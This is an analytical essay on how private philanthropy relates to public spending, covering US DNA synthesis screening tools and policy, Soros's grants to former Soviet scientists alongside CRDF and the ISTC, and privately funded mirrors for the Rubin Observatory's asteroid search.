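According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), companies began checking orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. They wanted to prevent misuse and protect themselves. A 2004 law set a minimum of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without authorisation, and companies worried that they might unwittingly fill an order for it. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by post. In 2009 five firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening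 protocol. The US health department issued voluntary guidance the following year.

Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and flags it if the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin. Staff confirm who the customer is and, when the software flags an order, ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many do, since researchers need such sequences to develop vaccines and tests. If doubts remain, the company can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

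### What IARPA paid for

The screening software of the time did not assess what a sequence does, and an expert often had to complete the screening. IARPA's *Fun GCAT* lists three things the new software had to determine for any sequence: its source organism, its biological functions, and how dangerous it is. IARPA hoped this would help catch both "bio-error", such as careless research, and "bio-terror".

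Battelle, Harvard, Signature Science, SRI International and Virginia Tech led the research teams. Six other institutions, including three national laboratories and the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, tested the results. John Julias, the official Matheny described in 2017, managed the programme with a budget of more than $50 million. A quarter of that, at least $12.5 million, was reserved for testing. Some research contracts were much smaller. Signature Science received $2.9 million in 2017, according to Intelligence Community News. ExecutiveBiz reported that it received another $1.9 million for the third phase, which it shared with partners including Rice University and the University of Maryland.

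IARPA reports a 500-fold gain in computational efficiency over the state of the art, but doesn't name the software it used for comparison. It also reports stable performance on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. The programme developed laboratory tests that revealed new functions for dozens of virus genes.

Fun GCAT produced three screening tools: FAST-NA, SeqScreen and ThreatSEQ. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, also credit the programme with a change in official guidance. The 2010 guidance covered matches of at least 200 base pairs, and the 2023 revision recommended screening down to 50. Companies and biosecurity experts had asked for roughly that change when the health department consulted them in 2020, but it was practical only if software could screen such short sequences reliably.

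Fun GCAT did not settle which sequences should count as dangerous. Palya and Nelson say the field still has no definition of a dangerous sequence precise enough for a regulator to enforce. They propose a five-year successor to Fun GCAT, with $65–80 million in defence or intelligence funding, that would begin by writing such a definition.

### The free tools and their funders

The Common Mechanism, the best documented of the free tools, began with a working group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the World Economic Forum organised. NTI is a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In 2020 the group called for a screening tool that any company in the world could use, and NTI assembled an international consortium of experts to design it. In February 2024 the project moved to a new organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative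 for Science (IBBIS). The tool came out that May, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis*.

Its developers knew about Fun GCAT. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, write that American programmes of this kind had produced resources that were not widely available, and that export controls restricted sharing them abroad. Foreign governments and companies also found it hard to trust software that organisations with close ties to US defence and intelligence had developed behind closed doors. These complaints are about who had paid for the research and who could use it, not its quality.

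NTI's consortium took its first database of harmful sequences entirely from public sources, and IBBIS gives away the screening software's code. The software compares an order with that database, then looks for the organism with the closest matching sequence. If that organism is a regulated bacterium, for example, the software checks whether thousands of harmless species share the gene, and can clear the order if they do.

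SecureDNA began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, two years into Fun GCAT, and focused on confidentiality. Customers' sequences are often trade secrets, and a database of dangerous sequences could itself be misused. SecureDNA, which is also free, compares the two in encrypted form, so neither side sees the other's data.

Several private funders have paid for parts of this work:

- Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, has provided core funding for IBBIS.
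- Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has given a grant that matches the fees companies pay to join the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group that is trying to agree on which sequences are dangerous.
- Sentinel also supported a project to test how DNA companies handle orders in practice, according to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*.

The details of the consortium's support come from Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026), an appeal on a website where projects look for donors. According to the appeal, the consortium had money until the end of 2026.

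In a second appeal, Manifund's *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open source DNA screening tool*, IBBIS asks for between $206,000 and $420,500 to develop the Common Mechanism for another year. Even the higher figure is less than a twentieth of Fun GCAT's average yearly budget. Total private spending on screening tools was higher, because it also includes NTI's costs from 2020 to 2023 and everything that donors gave to SecureDNA. IBBIS can maintain software on this budget, but it could not run a programme with five research teams, six testers and laboratory experiments.

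### What companies say about cost and false alarms

DNA keeps getting cheaper to make, but the cost of having experts review flagged orders isn't falling. Companies told the health department in 2020 that screening had therefore become a much larger share of their costs. Wheeler and colleagues add that a company must either hire specialists to build screening software or buy a commercial product.

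False alarms account for much of the expense, because dangerous sequences are so rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and 100 of them contain a sequence that deserves a closer look. Its software catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or 999 orders. Staff must then review more than ten false alarms for every correct match.

The tools did well in a blind trial by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. As the example shows, though, a company could use software this accurate and still spend most of its reviewing time on harmless orders. IARPA's 500-fold gain in computing efficiency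 would not help much either, because people do the reviewing.

The Common Mechanism addresses several of companies' concerns about screening. It is free apart from computing costs, and it runs on a company's own machines, so the company doesn't have to send customers' sequences elsewhere. It also limits false alarms by flagging only sequences linked to pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, though Wheeler and colleagues accept that this leaves out many sequences that could do harm. The government also narrowed its rules in 2024 after complaints. The draft covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism, but the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

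Careful screening means paying experts, so a firm that does it has higher costs than a rival that does not. This is one reason large companies have come to support compulsory screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) welcome this support but warn that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily and might use the rules to entrench themselves. They propose public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small companies do not have to build their own systems.

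According to Epstein and colleagues, some researchers object to screening requirements as largely for show, because universities and public funders already supervise the laboratories that buy most of this DNA. That argument is weaker for customers outside those institutions, whom nobody supervises in the same way.

### The government's purchasing rules

The US government has used its position as the main funder of DNA companies' customers to encourage screening, rather than requiring the companies to screen. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that would require anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Companies could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), and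 they vouched for their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics, for example, declared its compliance in *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*, citing the framework as the reason for the declaration.

The first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Officials missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied to them.

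The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises its main terms, which come fully into force in October 2027:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual letters of the sequence, with software that NIST has verified.
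- They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both the software and the suppliers.
- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and its eligibility for up to five years.

NIST's testing is the largest change from 2024, when companies only attested that they complied. But NIST's duties depend on available funds. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls verified screening real progress but notes that NIST has much to do in little time, with no guarantee of funding. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins argues that screening is only one tool among many and that vaccines and hospital preparedness also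 need more money.

The policy still does not bind companies that sell only to privately funded customers, and a later president could withdraw it. Two bipartisan bills would go further. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want dangerous sequences. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next session. In June, IBBIS and leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who had also called for compulsory screening in an open letter, which HEAL Security reprinted.

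### Whether private money completed the public research

The origins of the main tools do not fit a simple story in which the state does the research and donors finish it.

| Tool | Who built it | Relation to Fun GCAT |
|---|---|---|
| FAST-NA | Raytheon BBN | Came out of the programme |
| SeqScreen | Signature Science and Rice University | Came out of the programme |
| ThreatSEQ | Battelle | Came out of the programme |
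| Common Mechanism | NTI's consortium, then IBBIS | Separate; proposed in 2020, with a first database from public sources |
| SecureDNA | A project at the MIT Media Lab | Separate; began in 2019 |
| Aclid | A company of the same name | Separate; appeared after the programme ended |

The teams behind the first three tools kept improving them after IARPA's funding ended, so those tools did not need a foundation's money to survive. The non-profit groups made alternatives for users the American tools did not reach, which may have been more useful than completing Fun GCAT.

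Fun GCAT could still have helped the private tools indirectly. The Common Mechanism screens sequences of 50 or more nucleotides, the length in the 2023 guidance, which Palya and Nelson trace partly to IARPA's research. They also credit the programme with creating a network of experts who still work on common standards. Staff from Battelle, Raytheon BBN, IBBIS and Aclid later took part in a joint exercise that exposed weaknesses in screening software and helped correct them. The two efforts were therefore connected, though this does not show that the Common Mechanism would have been worse without Fun GCAT.

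The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found in 2015 that companies already widely followed the voluntary screening guidance. That was two years before Fun GCAT began and well before any of the free tools existed, so fear of liability and scandal better explains why those early adopters screened. The institute also predicted that a federal purchasing rule would give the rest a strong incentive to screen, because researchers with federal grants and contracts bought so much of the DNA. The Eurofins declaration fits that prediction, but Eurofins owns Blue Heron, one of the first companies to screen, so the rule may have changed its public statements more than its screening.

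Free software has not been enough. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but two years after IBBIS released its free tool, many companies still seem to have little reason to install one. The American rule may give some of them a reason, since Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. A small foreign company that wants those customers could comply by using the Common Mechanism, if NIST verifies it. The purchasing rule would then create demand for screening that the private grants had made cheaper to adopt.

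Donors may have had more influence on the rule itself. Sentinel Bio, a private funder, wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In its article *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) call the November policy a big step towards that goal and thank its "champions inside and outside of government". Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the Common Mechanism and advising on policy, joined Sentinel that same week to run its work on DNA security. Privately funded people were therefore close to the decisions, but this is a funder's account of its own field. A federal advisory board had proposed tying research money to compliant suppliers as early as 2006, long before IBBIS or Sentinel existed. The pandemic and fears about AI had also made two administrations keen to act.

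The additionality ratio for public research spending again looks close to zero, because nothing suggests that the private tools led IARPA or another agency to spend more. The government instead issued a rule, without settling who will pay to carry it out. As of June 2026, the privately supported consortium had published a plan for agreeing on which sequences are dangerous but no finished standard, and NIST now has the same task. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which can legally accept gifts, so a foundation could probably help pay for the standards directly. The foundation would then be funding the agency that decides whether tools like IBBIS's are good enough, which would be a conflict of interest if it also supported IBBIS.

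## George Soros, the US government and former Soviet weapons scientists

In both IARPA cases the government paid for research first, and private funders worked beside it or took up the subject afterwards. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, however, the financier George Soros began paying tens of thousands of former Soviet scientists while Western governments were still working out what to do. In 1995 he and the Pentagon put equal amounts into a new foundation for joint research. Soros mainly wanted to save Soviet science, while the Pentagon worried that people who knew how to make weapons might sell their skills.

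### The crisis and the Nunn–Lugar law

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The economist Ina Ganguli interviewed scientists in several former Soviet republics for the working paper *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011). Some remembered earning $7 a month, and many had gone unpaid for a time.

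Some of these people had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a GAO audit (Christoff 2001), puts the number of Soviet weapons scientists at between 30,000 and 75,000. Igor Domaradskij, who had worked at the bioweapons institute in Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).

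Philanthropy had already played a part in the American response. In 1991 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, was funding research at Harvard by the physicist Ashton Carter and colleagues into what would happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the country broke up. That November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, helped bring the researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Within weeks Congress passed the senators' bill, which let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help the Soviet republics secure and destroy their weapons.

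Carnegie's grant was small-scale seed funding. But Nunn had already tried to pass a larger aid package that autumn, so the Harvard study probably influenced what the law would fund more than whether it would pass. Later programmes under the law tried to create civilian jobs for weapons scientists. The Arms Control Association traces these programmes to the fear that Iran or North Korea would hire scientists who could not earn a living at home.

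### The International Science Foundation

Physicists proposed a rescue fund months before Soros offered one. In June 1992 Physics Today described a plan by Lev Okun and Mikhail Voloshin for an international fund that would spend about $100 million a year. They estimated that the former Soviet Union had between 2,000 and 7,000 senior researchers in fundamental science, and they wanted to give each leading researcher $20,000 to $25,000.

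Soros announced his International Science Foundation (ISF) on 9 December 1992 and promised $100 million over two years, far more than any government or private programme was then spending on the problem. Physics Today reported his estimate that this equalled a fifth of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate of the day. Ganguli writes that the foundation ran nine programmes between 1993 and 1997 and that Soros reportedly spent over $250 million on them.

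The best-known programme gave scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. Soros wanted the money distributed quickly, and the foundation did it in four months by not using reviewers. Applicants qualified automatically if they had published at least three articles in leading journals since 1988 and certified that they meant to spend most of 1993 on research and that, in the previous year, they had earned no more than $1,000 and worked abroad for no more than three months. Nobody checked how recipients spent the money, and many remember living on it.

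More than 26,000 scientists received these emergency grants. About 2,000 of them, who had articles in the most cited journals, received another $1,000 to divide among their research teams. The two kinds of grant cost roughly $15 million together, so most of Soros's money went elsewhere. Some of it paid for journals and conference travel, and about $46 million went into longer research grants of $10,000 to $100,000, according to The Moscow Times' *US Will Not Fund Soros Project*. The foundation did use peer review for these longer grants. Webb's *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science* describes panels from American scientific societies and more than 200 American and European scientists, who expected to fund 10 to 20 per cent of the proposals.

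Soros hoped his example would draw in Western governments, and he offered to match what others gave. The US government declined to contribute. About three years after the launch, he cut the foundation back, saying he had always intended it as a stopgap. Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* reports that the foundation worried most that other donors, inside and outside the former Soviet states, had not followed with more permanent grants. By its own account, then, the foundation largely failed to draw in public money.

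### The Civilian Research and Development Foundation

In October 1992, two months before Soros's announcement, Congress passed a law allowing the director of NSF to establish a non-governmental foundation for joint research with the former Soviet republics. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had proposed it. Under *22 USC 5861*, the foundation's purposes included giving scientists and engineers "alternatives to emigration" and helping convert military industry to civilian work.

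The US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF) took almost three years to open. NSF's *New Foundation to Support Research Collaborations* (1995) explains that the agency spent more than two of those years working on a charter, at first with the government's standards institute and later with the Defense and State Departments, the White House science office and the Soros Foundation. Soros then gave NSF $5 million, the Defense Department added $5 million from its Nunn–Lugar funds, and President Clinton announced CRDF in Moscow in May 1995.

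Accounts differ on who matched whom. NSF described the Pentagon's half of the money as the matching contribution, while the American Physical Society gave that label to Soros's half. Wulf told the House science committee in 2008 that the initial funding came from the Defense Department and NSF. He left out Soros, presumably because Soros's gift had passed through NSF.

Whichever came first, the gift probably helped turn a dormant law into a working foundation. It is less clear that the gift increased public spending, because the Pentagon's $5 million came from a fund that Congress had already set aside for the former Soviet Union. That fund was then also paying for the government's own programme for weapons scientists, so some of the money might have reached similar people anyway.

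Soros had little formal control over what followed. NSF appointed the ten board members and listed none of them as affiliated with his foundations. Peter Raven of the Missouri Botanical Garden chaired the board, and the other members included a Nobel-winning chemist, a Marine colonel and someone from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Gloria Duffy, a board member from Stanford who was chair by 2005, had coordinated the Pentagon's threat-reduction work under Clinton, according to the Congressional Record (2005). The board set priorities, and outside reviewers judged the proposals on merit. The first call, in November 1995, invited joint teams of American and former Soviet scientists to propose projects in any civilian field. As with the Gates Foundation's agricultural programme at NSF, the donor's best chance to shape the work came while the partners were drafting the charter.

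Besides providing money, Soros let other donors send their grants through the ISF, which a special government order had exempted from Russian taxes and customs duties. No other foreign foundation had that privilege until 1995. The Open Society Archives' *Grant Assistance Program Files* put the ISF's share of all philanthropic aid to the former Soviet countries at more than a third and the saving at $4.5 million. CRDF, which got half its starting money from the Pentagon, was one of the largest users and relied on Soros's network to pay its grantees.

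The Soros gift was start-up money for CRDF. Federal agencies, chiefly the State Department, kept paying CRDF to run programmes for them and came to supply most of its income. Private foundations still contributed, but CRDF increasingly resembled a contractor that carried out public policy.

### The governments' own science centre

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in November 1992, a few weeks before Soros's announcement. It opened in Moscow in 1994, and a sister centre operated in Ukraine. Unlike the ISF, the ISTC set out to pay people who had worked on weapons.

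| | ISF | CRDF | ISTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began work | 1993 | 1995 | 1994 |
| First funders | Soros, $100 million | Soros and the Defense Department, $5 million each | Member governments |
| Who governed it | A board with Russian and American members | A board appointed by NSF | Member governments |
| Who chose the projects | A publication rule for emergency grants; peer reviewers for larger ones | Merit reviewers | For US money, officials from several agencies |
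| Intended recipients | Basic scientists | Civilian researchers, including former defence scientists | Weapons scientists |

The government programme started later but was much larger. GAO reported in its 2001 audit that Congress had appropriated $227 million for the two centres since 1994. The money came from the Pentagon until 1996, when the State Department took over responsibility, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons*. By December 2007 the ISTC had funded 2,578 proposals with 69,218 participants, using $785.2 million from all its donors, according to Gerber and Ball's *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2008). That is about $11,300 per participant, more than twenty times one of Soros's emergency grants.

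The ISTC's founders had agreed on it before Soros committed any money, so he can hardly have brought about that public spending. The ISF's advantage was speed, as it had paid its emergency grants before the ISTC opened.

### The effect of a $500 grant

Simple comparisons between scientists who win grants and those who do not tend to exaggerate what the money achieved, because the winners are usually better to begin with. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the working paper, avoids this problem by comparing scientists who only just met Soros's publication rule with others who only just missed it.

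To be eligible for $500, a scientist needed three qualifying articles published in 1988 or later. This cutoff could separate two otherwise similar physicists in Moscow. If each had published two qualifying articles in 1992 and one earlier article, the physicist whose earlier article came out in 1988 could get the money, but the one whose article came out in 1987 could not.

Many eligible scientists never applied, and some who seem to have been ineligible appear among the recipients, partly because Ganguli had to match names across databases. So crossing the threshold did not take the share of scientists with grants from zero to 100 per cent. In the 2011 version it raised the share by about 15 percentage points. It also raised the average number of articles published in 1994–1997 by about 0.4. If the grants caused that whole rise, it must have come from the extra 15 scientists in every 100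 who received money:

effect per grant = rise in articles / rise in share with grants = 0.4 / 0.15 ≈ 2.7 articles

This is a rough calculation from a graph. The full estimates, which adjust for how long each scientist had been publishing, are a little lower:

| Outcome | Scientists just below the threshold | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 (weak evidence) |
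| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Published from abroad after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (not statistically significant) |

The grants more than doubled the recipients' output in the first few years, and Ganguli puts the cost at about $100 per additional article. They kept people in research mainly outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and other funders scarcer. Among Moscow scientists, the estimated effect on staying in research was indistinguishable from zero, but those who stayed became 32 percentage points less likely to move abroad. The extra $1,000 for leading scientists' teams raised the leaders' output by about 8 per cent but also raised their emigration by nearly 6 percentage points, perhaps because it kept them productive enough for foreign universities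 to want them.

The design is good, and two tests on invented thresholds found no similar jump. The main estimates are weaker on precision. They compare scientists by the year of their earliest qualifying article, which gives only nine groups, and with so few groups the usual methods tend to understate uncertainty. The results also describe only scientists near the threshold, who had two or three articles in about five years. Still, a second method, which follows the same scientists over time, also found an increase. Being eligible for a grant, whether or not the scientist took one, raised yearly output by about 20 per cent.

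Ganguli attributes the large effect to the collapse in state funding, because studies of grants in rich countries have often found little effect. A $500 grant changes more for someone with no salary than for a well-funded laboratory. The grants' additionality was high because so little state funding remained for private money to displace.

None of this evidence measures the spread of weapons. Ganguli studied basic scientists, most of them in the Academy of Sciences and similar institutes, and counted people as having stayed in research if they published. A scientist who stopped publishing after joining an Iranian missile laboratory would therefore be counted as having left research, just like one who left to open a shop.

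### Would they have worked for hostile states?

Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes, using a Russian polling firm that conducted the interviews between November 2002 and January 2003. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the ISTC. About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, which *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) calls "rogue" states. The figure was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the rest. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to consider such work than scientists whose only grants were Russian.

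Ball concluded that "the programs work". The 13-point gap is consistent with that, but Western reviewers had chosen the recipients instead of using a threshold like Soros's. The recipients may already have had better prospects in Russia or the West, and so less reason to consider Iran. The interviewers also told people that the survey would evaluate Western aid. Scientists living partly on that aid might have understated their willingness to go in order to seem loyal, or exaggerated it to keep the aid coming. The survey also asked only what people would consider, not what they had done.

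The survey also missed the people who worried governments most. The Atomic Energy Ministry refused access to its institutes, and the sample left out other closed weapons establishments. The journal's abstract refers to "Russian WMD scientists", but Gerber and Ball wrote in a later article that they had surveyed open institutes that combined civilian and military research. In 2004 they did survey 600 scientists at 11 closed biological institutes, on condition that the institutes' own employees asked the questions. They found very similar attitudes to grants and scientific duty, but doubted whether answers given to a colleague were reliable.

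*Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001), a survey by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation, covered five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month, and 58 per cent of experts had to take second jobs. Only 14 per cent of the experts wanted to work outside Russia, and 6 per cent were interested in moving "any place at all". The figures suggest a threat existed, but they do not compare people who received aid with people who did not.

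### Who received the money meant for weapons scientists

The US Energy Department said its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention programme had engaged more than 16,770 scientists in Russia and other countries. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2008) examined 97 of the programme's projects, involving about 6,450 scientists, and found that more than half of these scientists did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The auditors also could not verify the department's figures on the private-sector jobs it had created, and criticised it for having no plan to end the programme.

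The Energy Department agreed that it needed better records of scientists' backgrounds but rejected the GAO's overall conclusion, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). The department could have cited Ball and Gerber's survey for some support. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more willing to go to a hostile state than those who had not, and a good microbiologist could be useful to a bioweapons programme without having worked in one. Even so, Congress had funded a programme for weapons scientists, and much of the money went to other people.

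According to Internet Scout's summary, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an earlier GAO audit found that one of the Energy Department's two programmes spent 63 per cent of its funds in the United States, and that some of the scientists were still assisting weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere. A scientist with a grant for civilian research can still do weapons work during the rest of the week. The grant may even make that easier, if the institute uses the salary it has saved to keep its military projects going.

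These audits covered the Energy Department and did not directly assess CRDF or the ISF. But Soros's rule would have done badly on the same test, because it favoured scientists who published in open journals, which weapons scientists often could not do. The rule was reasonable for someone who wanted to save basic science, but it also means that the grants with the best evidence behind them went mostly to people outside the weapons programmes.

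No one has the figures to show whether aid slowed the spread of weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia* cites Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, who said that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the main Soviet bioweapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that were seeking such weapons. Knowledge could also spread without scientists emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how it increasingly left Russia through foreigners who came to study there, and report that in July 1998 the government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A grant that kept a missile engineer at such a university would have prevented emigration but might still have helped Iran.

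There is fairly strong evidence that small grants kept scientists in research, but at best suggestive evidence that they made scientists less willing to help hostile states. It remains unknown whether fewer weapons spread as a result. Soros cannot fairly be faulted for this, since he had promised to rescue science, but governments justified their much larger spending mainly on security grounds.

### Russia turns the funders away

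As oil money refilled the state budget in the 2000s, Russian officials came to see the aid as unnecessary. One told GAO auditors that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. By 2010 Russia was paying for its own ambitious science programmes and wanted emigrants to take part. Borissova Saleh (2026) recalls in *Russia's Scientists Were an Asset to the Kremlin. Then They Became 'Undesirable.'* that members of the Russian-speaking Academic Science Association, a network of scientists abroad, won some of the state's largest grants and met Vladimir Putin to argue for fairer funding.

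Russia later grew suspicious of this cooperation. It let its original Nunn–Lugar agreement expire in 2013 and left the ISTC in 2015, and the centre moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan. In November 2015 Russian prosecutors declared Soros's Open Society Foundations "undesirable", which means that Russians who work with them can be prosecuted. In 2026 the Russian government applied the same label to the Academic Science Association and the University of California, Berkeley. The association had stopped operating in Russia in 2019, but Borissova Saleh writes that some members now have to choose between leaving it and cutting their ties with home.

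The ISF closed in the 1990s, as Soros had planned. CRDF survives as CRDF Global, which works in many countries and describes its business as logistics, programme management and training for partners. Its typical client is no longer a scientist in Moscow. The emergency grant has had a more direct successor in Ukraine. *Ukrainian science is struggling, threatening long-term economic recovery*, an article in The Conversation, reports that in 2023 the Simons Foundation in New York paid year-long stipends to 405 scientists who had stayed in Ukraine during the war. The article cites the results of Soros's grants as a reason to provide more support of this kind.

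## Private money in the search for dangerous asteroids

George Brown, the congressman who proposed the law behind CRDF, also wanted NASA, the US space agency, to look for asteroids that might hit Earth. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 45 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. In the 1990s Brown's committee pressed NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre across within ten years. NASA did so, according to *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025), an account of a House hearing. In 2005 Congress passed an act named after the late congressman that gave NASA until 2020 to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. A 140-metre object could devastate a region, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

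NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. Its *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 known asteroids larger than 140 metres and an estimated 14,000 still to find, so the search was about 45 per cent complete. On those figures, astronomers would need to find roughly 11,500 more to reach the goal. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, estimated that the agency had located about 40 per cent of some 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) lists 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, most of them smaller than 140 metres.

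Two men who had made their fortunes at Microsoft paid for the mirrors of a large public telescope in Chile, which would look for asteroids among many other things. A foundation led by former astronauts instead tried to pay for an entire space telescope dedicated to finding asteroids.

### Why the remaining asteroids are hard to find

Most telescopes on the ground search for sunlight that asteroids reflect, and many asteroids are very dark. At a given distance, the amount of light depends roughly on two things:

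reflected light ∝ reflectivity × diameter²

A 140-metre asteroid that reflects 4 per cent of the light falling on it looks about as bright as a 56-metre asteroid that reflects 25 per cent. The larger one is far more dangerous but no easier to spot, and astronomers cannot tell the two apart by brightness alone.

Heat is a better guide to size. A dark asteroid absorbs nearly all the sunlight that hits it and gives off the energy as infrared radiation. The atmosphere blocks much of this radiation and also glows in the infrared, so a sensitive infrared survey has to work from space. A space telescope can also look closer to the Sun, in parts of the sky that are above the horizon mostly during the day.

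### Mirrors for the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory is on a mountain in northern Chile. In January 2008, when it was still called the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, the project announced $20 million from a fund belonging to Charles Simonyi, a former Microsoft executive, and $10 million from Bill Gates. The money would pay for the telescope's three large mirrors, according to Rubin Observatory's *LSST Receives $30 Million from Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates* (2008). Associated Press' *Gates donates to telescope project* (2008) gave the project's total cost as nearly $400 million and the expected start of observations as 2015.

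Simonyi later told GeekWire that Gates liked the idea but had other giving priorities, and suggested that Simonyi make the "founding investment". The project was already eight years old by then. NOIRLab's *LSST Receives $30 Million from Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates* (2008) notes that the national optical observatory was leading work on the telescope's design and site. American astronomers had recommended a telescope of this type in their 2001 national review of priorities. The donors provided seed funding for construction but did not choose or design the project.

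Simonyi and Gates chose to pay for the mirrors, which would take more than five years to cast, cool and polish. A delay in starting them could have held up the whole project, and Donald Sweeney, its manager, said the gifts kept it on schedule. Starting early also reduced technical risk, because engineers could discover flaws in casting or polishing a mirror 8.4 metres across before a government had paid for a building to put it in. In exchange, the donors risked paying for mirrors that would go unused if the agencies refused to build the telescope.

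NSF approved construction in 2014, six years after donors gave the money for the mirrors, and the Energy Department approved construction of the camera in 2015. The head start probably saved less time than the donors had hoped. Mirrors begun in 2014 might have been ready by about 2020, and the observatory didn't release its first images until June 2025, ten years later than the Associated Press had expected. The gifts' more lasting benefit may have been to let officials approve a telescope whose main optics were already well advanced.

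NSF's share of the construction cost rose from $473 million to about $571 million, and the Energy Department spent about $168 million on the camera. Public spending totaled roughly $740 million, a leverage of nearly 25 on the $30 million gift. The agencies would probably have spent much of that $740 million without the gift (G0). The astronomers' next review, in 2010, ranked the telescope first among large ground-based projects, so it had a good chance of approval even without Simonyi's money.

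Still, the gift did not need to change much to be worthwhile. If it raised the chance of approval by 4 percentage points, it brought in an average of about $30 million in public money, or one public dollar for each private one:

0.04 × $740 million ≈ $30 million

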